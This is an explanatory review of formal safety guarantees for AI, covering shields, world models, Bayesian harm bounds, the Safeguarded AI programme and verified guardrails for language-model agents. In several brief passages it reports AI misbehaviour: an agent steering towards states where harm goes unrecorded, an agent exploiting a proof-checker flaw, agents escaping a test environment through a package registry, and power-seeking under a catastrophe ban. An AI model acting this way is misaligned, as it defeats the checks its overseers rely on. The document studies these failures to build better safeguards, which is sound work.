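Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying some AI systems for a fixed period, after which each system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. In the sloping floor example, someone would have to add a safe mode, such as a wedge under the wheel.

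### Six assumptions

A guarantee for each step relies on six assumptions:

- The shield can observe the state well enough.
- The model includes every transition that can occur.
- Disturbances stay within known bounds.
- The fallback works.
- The specification captures the harm.
- The time step is fine enough.

**Observation.** If the cart's distance sensor can be off by one unit, a cart that seems to be at (6, 4) may be at (5, 4), where it can no longer stop even on a dry floor. Engineers can allow for this by subtracting the largest possible error from every reading. An AI agent has no such sensor for most of what matters. Pandya and colleagues therefore define the safe set in terms of the agent's internal estimate of the world, which it forms from conversations, descriptions and measurements. Their guarantee holds in the real world only if that estimate is accurate enough.

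In their survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe how a mistaken estimate could lead to an accident. A robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view, and its internal state no longer tracks the obstacle's position. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. They also warn that a learned model may keep only the information that helps with its task. It can then treat two situations as the same even though an action that is safe in one is dangerous in the other.

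**Transitions.** The simple cart model gets transitions wrong because it leaves out slip. In software, an unguarded route to the outside world is a transition missing from the model, so a shield needs complete mediation.

**Disturbances.** Fulton and Platzer assume that the largest disturbance D is weaker than the car's brakes B. Their stopping distance is v²/(2(B − D)), which grows quickly as D approaches B. At 20 metres per second with B = 8, the car needs about 29 metres if D = 1, 50 metres if D = 4 and 200 metres if D = 7. No distance is enough if D = 8, or if the disturbance is Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit.

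**Fallback.** The conditions that make a fallback necessary may also stop it from working. Ice, for example, can make a car slide towards an obstacle and also weaken its brakes. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup system with fewer safety rules to maintain and its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. This helps only if the backup does not share a vulnerable part, such as a camera, with the main system.

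**Specification.** A shield for the shopping assistant in the first section can block every purchase that would take the user's bank balance below the cost of living. But an assistant trained to complete purchases might pay by credit card instead, which would put the user in debt while the balance stayed above that level.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises against it. A shield may even make this more likely, because it blocks the routes that the specification covers and leaves only those it misses. Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even if they can't formally define what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian.

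**Time step.** If a barrier comes down across the track at distance 4, a cart that moves from distance 5 to 2 in one step is never at distance 4 in the model, so the model shows no collision. Steps can also take longer than the designers assumed. With the numbers used earlier, Fulton and Platzer's car, travelling at 20 metres per second, may accelerate if the obstacle is more than about 43 metres away and the car makes its next decision within half a second. If the computer takes a full second, the car needs about 59 metres, so a car that started accelerating 45 metres from the obstacle could crash.

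Errors in the model add up over time, as small risks of failure do. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The estimate is pessimistic because it counts every modelling error as a disaster, but it shows why a long-running system needs either a very accurate model or one whose errors are nearly all on the side of caution.

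### Ways to allow for ignorance

Engineers can rarely remove all their uncertainty about the world, so they build it into the model. One way is to list everything that might happen and require safety in every case, as the cautious cart model does with slip. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which may be too complex to model both accurately and understandably. The model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks all of them.

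The drawback is that such sets grow over time. If we assume only that a pedestrian has a top speed of 2 metres per second, then after ten seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle 40 metres across. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that this kind of caution limits reachability analysis of neural-network controllers to a few seconds at most in practice, which is of little use for a flight of several hours. An invariant avoids this growth because proving it requires checking only one step ahead.

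#### Ranges of probabilities

Planning for a slip at every step is wasteful if slips are rare. An *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the analysis assumes the worst values within those ranges. Suppose the probability of a slip at each moving step is between 5% and 20%, whatever happened before. Braking from speed 4 takes three moving steps and covers six units if there are no slips.

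- At distance 8, the cart crashes only if it slips three times, so the probability is at most 0.2³ = 0.8%.
- At distance 7, two slips are enough, and the bound is 10.4%.
- At distance 6, one slip is enough, and the bound is 48.8%.

A designer who accepts a 1% risk could therefore treat (8, 4) as safe. But "whatever happened before" is a strong assumption. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten, and on wet days the cart slips at every moving step. Engineers who combine the records from all days will find a slip rate of 10%, well inside the range. Yet a cart at (8, 4) always crashes on a wet day, so the risk is 10% instead of 0.8%. To avoid this mistake, the engineers need to include the floor's condition in the state or use a much wider range.

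#### Bayesian bounds on harm

Someone still has to choose those ranges. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask whether a system could instead learn from data how risky each proposed action might be, without knowing the true model of the world. They start from a collection of theories, each of which predicts both the data and the probability that a given action causes harm. Each theory τ has a prior weight P(τ), and Bayes' rule updates it after the system observes data D:

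P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

They illustrate the difficulty with a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can hide a danger if the expert who is right is in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm would be safe, but real theories are not all equally plausible, and a far-fetched one could block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore select the theory that maximises

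P(τ | D) × P(harm | action, τ),

and use its probability of harm as the bound. They call this theory "cautious" but plausible.

Suppose the cart is parked one unit from the wall and the driver proposes moving at speed 1. The cart crashes if it slips. Under three theories, the chance of a slip is 1%, 10% and 50% respectively, and the theories start with equal weight. After 20 moving steps without a slip, their weights are about 87%, 13% and one in a million. The weighted average chance of a crash is 2.2%. The product of weight and harm is largest for the 10% theory, so the bound is 10%. A shield with a 5% limit would block the move if it used the bound but allow it if it used the average.

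Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true probability of harm does not exceed this bound. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability. They also derive a bound for data that are not independent, such as an agent's observations as it acts.

The theorem for independent data doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the cart example, the bound drops to 1% after 25 steps without a slip. If the true slip rate is 10%, the cart still has about a 7% chance of going 25 steps without a slip, and the bound is then ten times too low.

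More data cannot fix a list of theories that leaves out the true one. If the cart slips 80% of the time, the weight moves to the 50% theory because it is the closest. The bound then settles at 50%, which is too low. None of the three theories describes a floor that is slippery only on wet days, either. Assuming that the prior includes the truth therefore serves much the same purpose as requiring a worst-case model to include every transition.

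The Bayesian approach spares developers from writing a formal definition of harm. They do need data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce such data to future work. Bengio and colleagues also point out that an agent might tamper with the guardrail by steering towards unusual states in which harm goes unrecorded.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that could serve as such a guardrail. Developers would train it to approximate the Bayesian weights and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. If the guardrail predicts that releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a fallback.

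The 2026 paper states that its safety guarantee is relative to the Bayesian prediction, not to the truth. Too little data, a bad prior or the wrong family of theories can mislead even an honest predictor, and the guarantee does not cover these mistakes.

### Detecting that the model is wrong

A system can check its world model as it runs by comparing predictions with observations. Fulton and Platzer describe a *model monitor*, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X can generate from a proved model. After each step, the monitor tests whether the model's equations allow the change from the old measurements to the new ones. Mitsch explains that such monitors make a proof's assumptions about the environment explicit and can switch the system to a fallback when one fails.

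In the cart example, the simple model predicts that braking at (8, 4) leads to (5, 3). On the slippery floor, the sensor shows (4, 3), so the monitor detects the problem after one step. By then the cart can't stop in time, because at speed 3 it needs 5 units to stop on this floor and has only 4. A monitor can detect a slip only after it has happened, so the shield must already have left the cart enough room to stop after one.

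Monitors are more useful if the system can test its model while little is at stake. Fulton and Platzer describe an algorithm that keeps several candidate models, allows only actions that are safe in all of them, and discards any that the observations contradict. Suppose one candidate for the cart has no slip and another has slip at every moving step. From rest at distance 10, the cart can safely move at speed 1 under both. If the cart ends up at distance 9, the floor is not slippery, and if it ends up at 8, the floor is slippery. One step is therefore enough to choose the right model, provided that one of the candidates is correct and the rest of the floor behaves the same way.

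It is less clear what a system should do when every candidate model has failed. In a basic version of Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm, the shield stops restricting actions, since the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. A refined version rewards the learner for reducing the gap between prediction and observation. In experiments, this quickly returned the system to conditions the model described, but Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the guarantee lapses in the meantime unless the deviations are bounded. If harm would be irreversible, switching to a fallback that doesn't rely on the failed model seems better than letting the learner experiment.

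A shield can also avoid situations in which its model is likely to be wrong. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained seven neural networks to predict what a simulated machine would do next. The networks' predictions tend to disagree where training data is scarce, so a learned shield had to avoid regions of strong disagreement as well as failures. As the machine collected more data, the region where the predictions agreed grew and the shield became less restrictive.

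In one task, a cart had to carry an upright pole almost to the end of its track without running off or letting the pole tilt more than about 24 degrees. Eisele and colleagues trained with ten random seeds and counted at most one failure per seed. They also tested a walking robot with 17 state variables. In both tasks, their method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with. A method with no safety mechanism earned higher rewards.

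Those counts leave out the initial data, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. The methods that could not use recorded data got the same number of uncounted practice steps. On a real machine, collecting this data could be the most dangerous part, unless suitable records already existed.

Eisele and colleagues compared the cart's learned model with the simulator to see whether agreement among the networks was a good sign of accuracy. In the first five rounds of one training run, every prediction they tested in the trusted region had an error below 0.01. This is good evidence that the approach works in a small simulated world, but not a guarantee, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Eisele and colleagues claim only a high probability of safety over a limited period, because their model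 allows unbounded noise.

### What any safety proof depends on

Even when a computer has accepted a proof that a system is safe, Kang and Kim identify four conditions that must hold for the deployed system to be safe:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
3. The formal definitions express what people mean by safety.
4. The deployed system can do nothing that the model leaves out.

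Proof checkers sometimes contain errors. Kang and Kim report that one 2026 release of Lean fixed a flaw that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and that another fixed three more found by AI testing. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to produce two different "proofs" of a false statement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a checker with such a flaw could certify any system as safe. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

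The assumption that the theory is consistent is less worrying. If a program is unsafe, some input makes it cause a violation after some number of steps, and the theory can prove this by following the run. If the theory also proved the program safe, it would contradict itself, so a consistent theory cannot prove that an unsafe program is safe. The theory cannot prove its own consistency, but every proof in it relies on this assumption, which mathematicians have studied for about a century.

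Definitions and models cause more trouble in practice. The rule about the bank balance is a poor definition of financial harm, and proving that the assistant obeys it would not reveal the problem. Apart from the specification, the six assumptions behind a shield all concern whether the model matches the deployed system. Kang and Kim classify the July 2026 failure of OpenAI's test environment as a mismatch of this kind. The tests treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

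Kang and Kim argue that many proofs can share the first three conditions, but that someone must check the model against reality for each deployed system. This seems too optimistic about definitions, because a new system usually needs its own safety specification. They are right, though, that no proof within the model can show that the model fits the world. Someone has to compare the two, in the cart's case by measuring how far it travels on the actual floor.

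## Whether such a model can be built for the open world

The harms that people most fear from AI involve human bodies, human decisions and deliberate attackers. These are harder to model than the distance a cart travels on a floor, which takes an afternoon to measure. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can model them well enough for a proof to be useful.

### Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless

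Much of the argument concerns a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines be required to prove that each sequence they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he replied that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that biologists cannot yet account for about 40% of the RNA in humans.

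Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that the only way to predict exactly what a new virus will do is to simulate it inside a body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. The simulation would also need a detailed map of the body to start from. A Google team's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would fill about 1.4 billion terabytes.

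Nora Ammann, who directs the UK research programme described at the end of this section, answers that a proof needs only a cautious bound, like the cart model that assumes a slip at every moving step, and doesn't need to predict the illness. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a checker could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. If the virus makes 10 proteins and the cells carry 3,000 kinds, that is 30,000 pairs, each involving only a tiny patch of membrane. The checker would also reject some useful gene therapies.

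This is a far smaller problem than simulating a body, and it shows that Dickson's standard was too demanding. It is still hard, because the checker is allowed to flag many harmless pairs but must never miss a dangerous one. Solving it would also cover only one route to harm. Dickson notes that someone could insert a sequence directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool, and a bacterium with an added toxin gene can make people ill without entering their cells. Each route would need its own bound, and there would be no bound for a route nobody had thought of. Ammann says that her full scheme, which adds a store of antibodies and widespread monitoring for threats, is beyond current capabilities.

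*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends a more modest goal as a realistic use of proof, which is to guarantee that the machine has screened every order for misuse. The essay suggests accepting many false alarms to miss few real threats. But the screening could still miss a dangerous sequence, as could the fixed list described earlier.

Attackers cause a similar problem in software. Proving that a program resists attack requires a model of that program, but proving that it doesn't threaten anything else requires a model of everything it might affect. One participant in the debate gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests and happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. A proof that this never happens would have to include the server's code.

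Omohundro says he aims to prove that infrastructure, such as a server, is safe against attacks by AI, rather than to prove how an AI will behave. This is a good approach where the defender can rebuild the target, but nobody can redesign the human body to make its safety easy to prove.

### Physical laws and engineering rules

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to use. Omohundro disagrees about physics, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together agree with every experiment so far at the energies of everyday life. His opponents reply that nobody could use those laws to work out how water freezes under pressure without also experimenting on water. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and add safety margins for whatever the approximations omit.

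Exact laws can sometimes give long-term guarantees without simulation. Omohundro's example is a mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Its total energy E = mv²/2 + kx²/2 never changes, so its displacement x can never exceed √(2E/k). This works because the system is simple enough to have an invariant, in this case its total energy. Critics doubt that a brain or a large neural network has an invariant as simple.

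Omohundro also points to the world's five million bridges. Engineers trust a new bridge because it follows design rules, and an AI that designs bridges could prove in Lean that its design follows them. Such a proof would usefully extend trust in the rules to the new bridge, but that trust comes from tests, lessons from past collapses and generous safety margins. A proof cannot supply that trust where no such record exists, as with engineered viruses.

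Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

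### Narrow applications, short horizons and help from AI

Defenders of the approach do not propose to model everything. Ammann thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, founded the programme that Ammann now directs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets similar conditions for its first applications:

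- The subject should be "known in principle", so that experts broadly agree on how it works and can measure what matters.
- It should be "predictable in principle", so that small errors in the starting conditions don't swamp the result.
- The main difficulty should be the number of moving parts.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann replies that one method could produce many narrow systems, and that secure power grids and software would limit the damage any AI could do. That is a fair case for the work, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant would be safe, and she doesn't claim that it does.

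Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather list the possible threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't happen. Ammann answers that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets others inspect them. But inspection helps only if someone notices the wrong assumption. For example, the testers knew about the package registry in OpenAI's test environment but misjudged what it could do.

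A guarantee that covers a shorter period requires less of a model. In one version of the Simplex architecture, a verifier has to check only about two steps ahead. This could work for a power grid if engineers have a proven backup controller, but it does little for DNA synthesis, because no backup controller can recall a virus after its release.

The defenders also hope that AI will write the models. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and it did. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he had doubts about modelling and measurement, which experts have spent millions of hours on and which are still far from what such proofs need. Ammann proposes AI assistants that draft parts of a model and look for counterexamples, while people audit the result.

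In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that the agent's own language model write a new world model whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar. The language model turns the agent's observations into a program in a formal modelling language. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise the program. Delgrange proposes this because existing ways to verify an agent while it learns need an accurate model of the dangers or full knowledge of the dynamics, or else do not scale. He writes that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings.

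Checking a model against the world remains difficult. In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but forklifts drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. Only observations of the warehouse can show that the model has left out the forklifts. AI can write candidate models much faster than people can, but choosing between them still requires measurements, and some measurements of a disease take years.

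### Specifying the absence of catastrophe

An AI that had to satisfy human values would need a formal statement of those values, and nobody has one. Dalrymple proposes specifying only that no catastrophe occurs, plus perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. People could then work out the question of values with less at stake.

In his proposal, a powerful AI stays in an isolated environment and hands over only a much smaller neural network to carry out the task, along with a proof that this network meets the specification in a model of the world. People check the model and the specification rather than the AI's plan, because scientific principles are usually far simpler than the designs that use them.

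A ban on catastrophe could still encourage an AI to seize power, since more power can nearly always make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Dalrymple would therefore cap the score, so that once the chance of success reaches, say, 98%, the AI gains nothing by raising that chance further. He would also penalise the AI for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI.

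But the AI could reduce that penalty by forcing people to behave as predicted, so the world model leaves human behaviour largely unspecified. If the AI cannot tell what people would have done, leaving them alone should be its best way to keep their behaviour close to that.

A critic asked how to define this distance from the normal course of events. Every useful action changes the future in many small ways, and the definition must permit those changes while forbidding propaganda. Without a workable definition, the penalty will forbid too much or too little.

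A ban on catastrophe still raises some questions of value. Another critic imagined machines that take the world apart, record how it was and use the records in an enormous computation. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the computation. A time limit on the AI's task makes such cases less pressing, but an AI could wait for the limit to pass.

Dalrymple accepts that catastrophe is hard to define, and thinks the main difficulty is connecting human concepts to physical mechanisms. His proposal shrinks the specification but requires a larger world model, because a catastrophe can happen in far more ways than a car crash can.

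A further objection in the same discussion concerned the size of that model. Some existing tools query a neural network state by state and combine the results into a probabilistic model that software can check. A model of the world would have far too many states for this. The analyst would have to either stop early and miss some states, or merge similar ones and depend on how well the merging works.

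Dalrymple replied that merging states can give a valid bound on the probability of failure even when the states form a continuum, if each merged transition has a range of probabilities, as in an interval Markov decision process. The bound may be too loose to justify using the AI's plan, but then the plan never leaves the isolated environment, so the method is useless rather than dangerous.

The cart example shows how quickly a valid bound can become useless. Suppose we group the cart's distances into the blocks 0–4, 5–9 and 10–12 and track only the block, which reduces the 65 states to 15. After each step, we must assume the cart could be anywhere in its block, including the end nearest the wall.

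| Speed | Distance needed, exact model | Distance needed, merged model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | No distance up to 12 is enough |

The merged model never classifies an unsafe state as safe, but it rules out speed 4. Finer blocks would fix this for a cart, but Dalrymple does not expect existing methods to scale to the whole world. He wants AI to guide the search for proofs, and a mathematical language in which models from different sciences can be combined. He calls that language the hard part, and he put the chance that the whole plan would work in time at about 30%.

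### What a proof about driving covers

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* argues for a much narrower guarantee, with three parts. The software runs on a verified operating-system kernel. A neural network drives, but simple verified code blocks any command that breaks the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal framework that defines how a car must drive so that it doesn't cause a crash. Engineers then add measured failure rates for the sensors.

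A simplified rule for following another car shows what such a proof involves. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The car behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the car ahead can brake at up to 8. The car behind needs 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 60 metres to stop, and the car ahead needs at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. So a gap of more than 35 metres prevents a collision, however the driver ahead brakes.

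But if the car ahead hits a parked lorry and stops instantly, the car behind needs all 60 metres to stop. At a gap of 40 metres it would obey the rule and still crash. The proof is still correct, because it covers only cases where the car ahead stops no faster than its brakes allow.

The essay's guarantee has similar limits. It does not cover a driver who rear-ends the car, a pedestrian who steps out illegally or a vandal who hides a stop sign. Dickson is therefore right that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash. The essay's guarantee is only that the car won't cause a crash, which the essay argues is all we ask of a careful human driver.

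That standard suits traffic, where the law already assigns blame, but it offers less reassurance about AI that other people may misuse. The essay notes that an AI that explained how to make a bioweapon would not itself have caused any harm. It suggests borrowing from the laws against assisting a crime, but says formalizing them would be difficult.

### People who respond to the AI

What a person does after talking to a chatbot depends partly on what the chatbot wrote, whereas a pedestrian's top speed doesn't depend on the software in an approaching car. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) include this influence in a formal model that extends shields from robots to conversations.

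Their state has three parts: the state of the world s, the AI's internal state z_AI and the person's internal state z_H, which includes beliefs and intentions. The person's state changes at each step according to

z_H′ = f(z_H, a_AI, a_H, o),

where a_AI is the AI's output, a_H is the person's action and o is whatever else the person observes. Nobody knows f, and the AI cannot observe z_H directly. It has only its own internal state, which summarises the conversation and anything else it has observed.

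The designers therefore choose a set A(z_AI) of actions that the person might take, given what the AI knows. The safe set is the same as in earlier sections, with the person in the role of the environment: the AI must be able to avoid failure whichever of those actions the person chooses. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a shield for conversations works with any AI behind it, provided that

- the starting state is safe,
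- the shield correctly predicts whether the fallback would succeed, and
- the person's actions stay within A.

In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. A shield should change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Whether the changed answer is safe depends entirely on A. If A contains everything a child could physically do, the safe set is empty, because the child may microwave a metal bowl after any answer or none. If A leaves out actions that the child knows to be dangerous, the warning makes the answer safe, but the guarantee no longer covers a child who ignores or misreads the warning.

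Choosing a sensible set between these extremes requires a model of how people react. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking language models to generate possible responses. That would probably improve on guesswork, but people could still respond in ways missing from the sample. Records of past conversations are also limited to how people reacted to earlier systems, and a more persuasive AI may lead people to do things that no record contains.

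The theorem also guarantees only that the AI will stay out of states in which the AI itself judges that harm may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not notice the psychological effect of a racist remark. An AI that overlooked such harm could satisfy the theorem while hurting people. In an informal test, GPT-4 recognised that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous, and found possible hazards in a conversation about making popcorn. This is encouraging for obvious physical dangers, but it is little evidence that an AI would recognise subtler ones.

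Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because learned models do not come with clear limits on their errors. Ammann sees a similar limit. A grid operator can average over millions of customers, but the outcome of a conversation may depend on one person.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test in this debate is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple's 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people model an application, check proofs about a second AI and let that AI act only within agreed limits. He hoped to show better performance and reliability than existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Each part of the programme was meant to disprove a sceptical claim.

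| Part of the 2024 plan | Claim to disprove | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling and proof tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. | ARIA expanded this part. |
| Machine learning | Training an AI to meet such a specification would not be competitive. | ARIA stopped it in November 2025. |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because ordinary AI would be more attractive. | ARIA dropped a planned call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. |

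Dalrymple also had a political aim. He argued that if governments and companies believed the gatekeeper route would take less than 15 years and yield at least 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime, they might rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only in that way.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the machine-learning part ended. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the abilities a special team would have developed. He also thought it likely that no applicant would pass the selection. The £18 million set aside for this part went to the tools instead.

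The applications changed for a different reason. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only those who choose to use it. An attacker who can download a powerful model has no reason to use one, but stronger defences help regardless of which model the attacker has.

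In the revised thesis of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. In its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals, ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", so the modelling problem remains but is confined to computers.

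None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model a physical system, so the changes do not show that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds were right. They don't help the defenders' case either, because the cancelled call would have funded the kind of demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds says he wants to see. Dalrymple also said that software offers much faster feedback, and that the programme needed results sooner because AI was moving so quickly. This suggests that physical applications would have taken longer, but not that they were impossible.

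In the thesis, Ammann keeps physical systems and scientific modelling as later goals and asks whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027. ARIA is also letting the existing projects finish. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine UK teams would work on safety guarantees for critical applications.

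One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. If a tool with a proven guarantee performs well there, it will be good evidence that the approach can work in fields that meet Dalrymple's conditions. A supply chain is complex, but people designed it and can measure most of it, unlike a new virus or a person's response to a chatbot.

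## Applying per-step guarantees to language-model agents

A language-model agent that works on a computer is easier to model than a virus or a conversation, because people built everything it acts on. It acts by asking other software to read a file, run a program or send data over a network. Often the request is a *typed call*, which names one operation from a fixed list and supplies arguments of a fixed kind, such as a recipient and an amount for a payment. A shield can compare the amount with a limit without interpreting any prose. The world model then has to track only a few things, such as what each file contains, what permissions the agent has and which other computers it can reach. A shield can also test a command on a copy of the files, check the result and discard the copy.

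How much this helps depends on the list of operations. Moon and Varshney warn that if the list includes a general shell, a program that runs any command typed into it, the guarantee is only as good as whatever restrains the shell. One shell command can start a script that opens hundreds of files. To restrain the shell, some agent products list command patterns that may run without a person's approval. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about isolating untrusted code, distrusts such lists and describes an attack that got past the one in Snowflake's Cortex agent. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is permitted to do.

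### One command from proposal to verdict

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a shield that judges a shell command by what it does instead of how it reads. In their example, an agent may read a company's inventory but must not send it to an outside website. It may upload a status report to the same site. The agent proposes three commands:

1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory over the report.
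3. Upload the report.

The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that looks only at the command must allow both or refuse both. Tether allows the first and refuses the third.

- It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The program can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
- A tracer records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file.
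- When the program tries to send data out, a proxy, which relays all network traffic, holds the request.
- Tether translates the record into one or more of 11 abstract actions, here "upload the report to this website".
- The policy looks up the report's label. The second command changed it from Public to Sensitive, and only Public files may go to this site.
- Tether drops the held request, discards the layer and leaves all labels as they were.

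If the policy had approved the upload, the proxy would have forwarded the request and Tether would have copied any changes to the real files. Tether only has to check what one program has just done, so it avoids the impossible task of predicting what every program will do.

The policy's state consists of a label σ(r) for each file or website r, a label T for everything the agent has read so far, and the agent's level of privilege. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Writing max for the higher of two labels, the main updates are:

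- reading r changes T to max(T, σ(r))
- writing to r changes σ(r) to max(σ(r), T)
- copying r to d changes σ(d) to σ(r), or to the label of d's folder if that is higher.

Reading raises T because the agent could repeat what it has read in anything it writes later. Copying a file without reading it does not change T, because the data never enters the agent's transcript. If the agent copies the inventory through ten temporary files, every copy keeps the Sensitive label, so one rule about uploads covers any number of copies.

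System calls do not show which bytes went where, so if a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data moved from the first to the second. This assumption causes some needless refusals but avoids missing a real transfer, like the cart model's allowance for a slip at every moving step.

### Guarantees that hold for any model

Tether's main test policy has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that it maintains seven invariants, from any starting state that meets their conditions and over action sequences of any length. One invariant keeps Secret data out of the agent's transcript. Suppose the transcript's label is at most Sensitive. Only two actions can raise it, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, and the policy refuses both when the resource or data is labeled Secret. The transcript's label therefore stays at most Sensitive after the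 next action and, by induction, throughout the run. The full proof must also track Secret data through copies.

Another invariant prevents an agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data from gaining administrator rights. A language model drafts the proofs, and Lean checks them. The proofs make no assumptions about the model that controls the agent.

Moon and Varshney's containment verification of PocketFlow, introduced earlier, is just as independent of the model, but the proof concerns the framework's own code. PocketFlow offers the AI four kinds of action. Their policy lets it read files only inside a workspace folder, call only approved tools and run only a limited number of steps. The proof compares two state machines. In the abstract one, every step complies with the policy. The detailed one describes how PocketFlow operates. They prove that

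1. the two machines start in matching states,
2. whatever action the AI returns, each step of the detailed machine matches a step of the abstract one, and the states still match afterwards, and
3. if the abstract step complies with the policy, so does the detailed step.

By induction, every step of the detailed machine complies. A refused action counts as a step with no external effect.

Language models also wrote these specifications and proofs. Each of four runs on two small agents used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the framework. That is little effort compared with the person-years that went into seL4, but PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

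A shield can also check several actions at once. In Zhou, Jiang and colleagues' *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), an AI drafts a short sequence of actions. A trusted verifier simulates the sequence and cuts it off before the first action that would break a constraint. A second test removes actions that are safe but wasteful. The system executes the longest opening stretch that satisfies

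g + V(s′) ≤ V(s) + τV(s),

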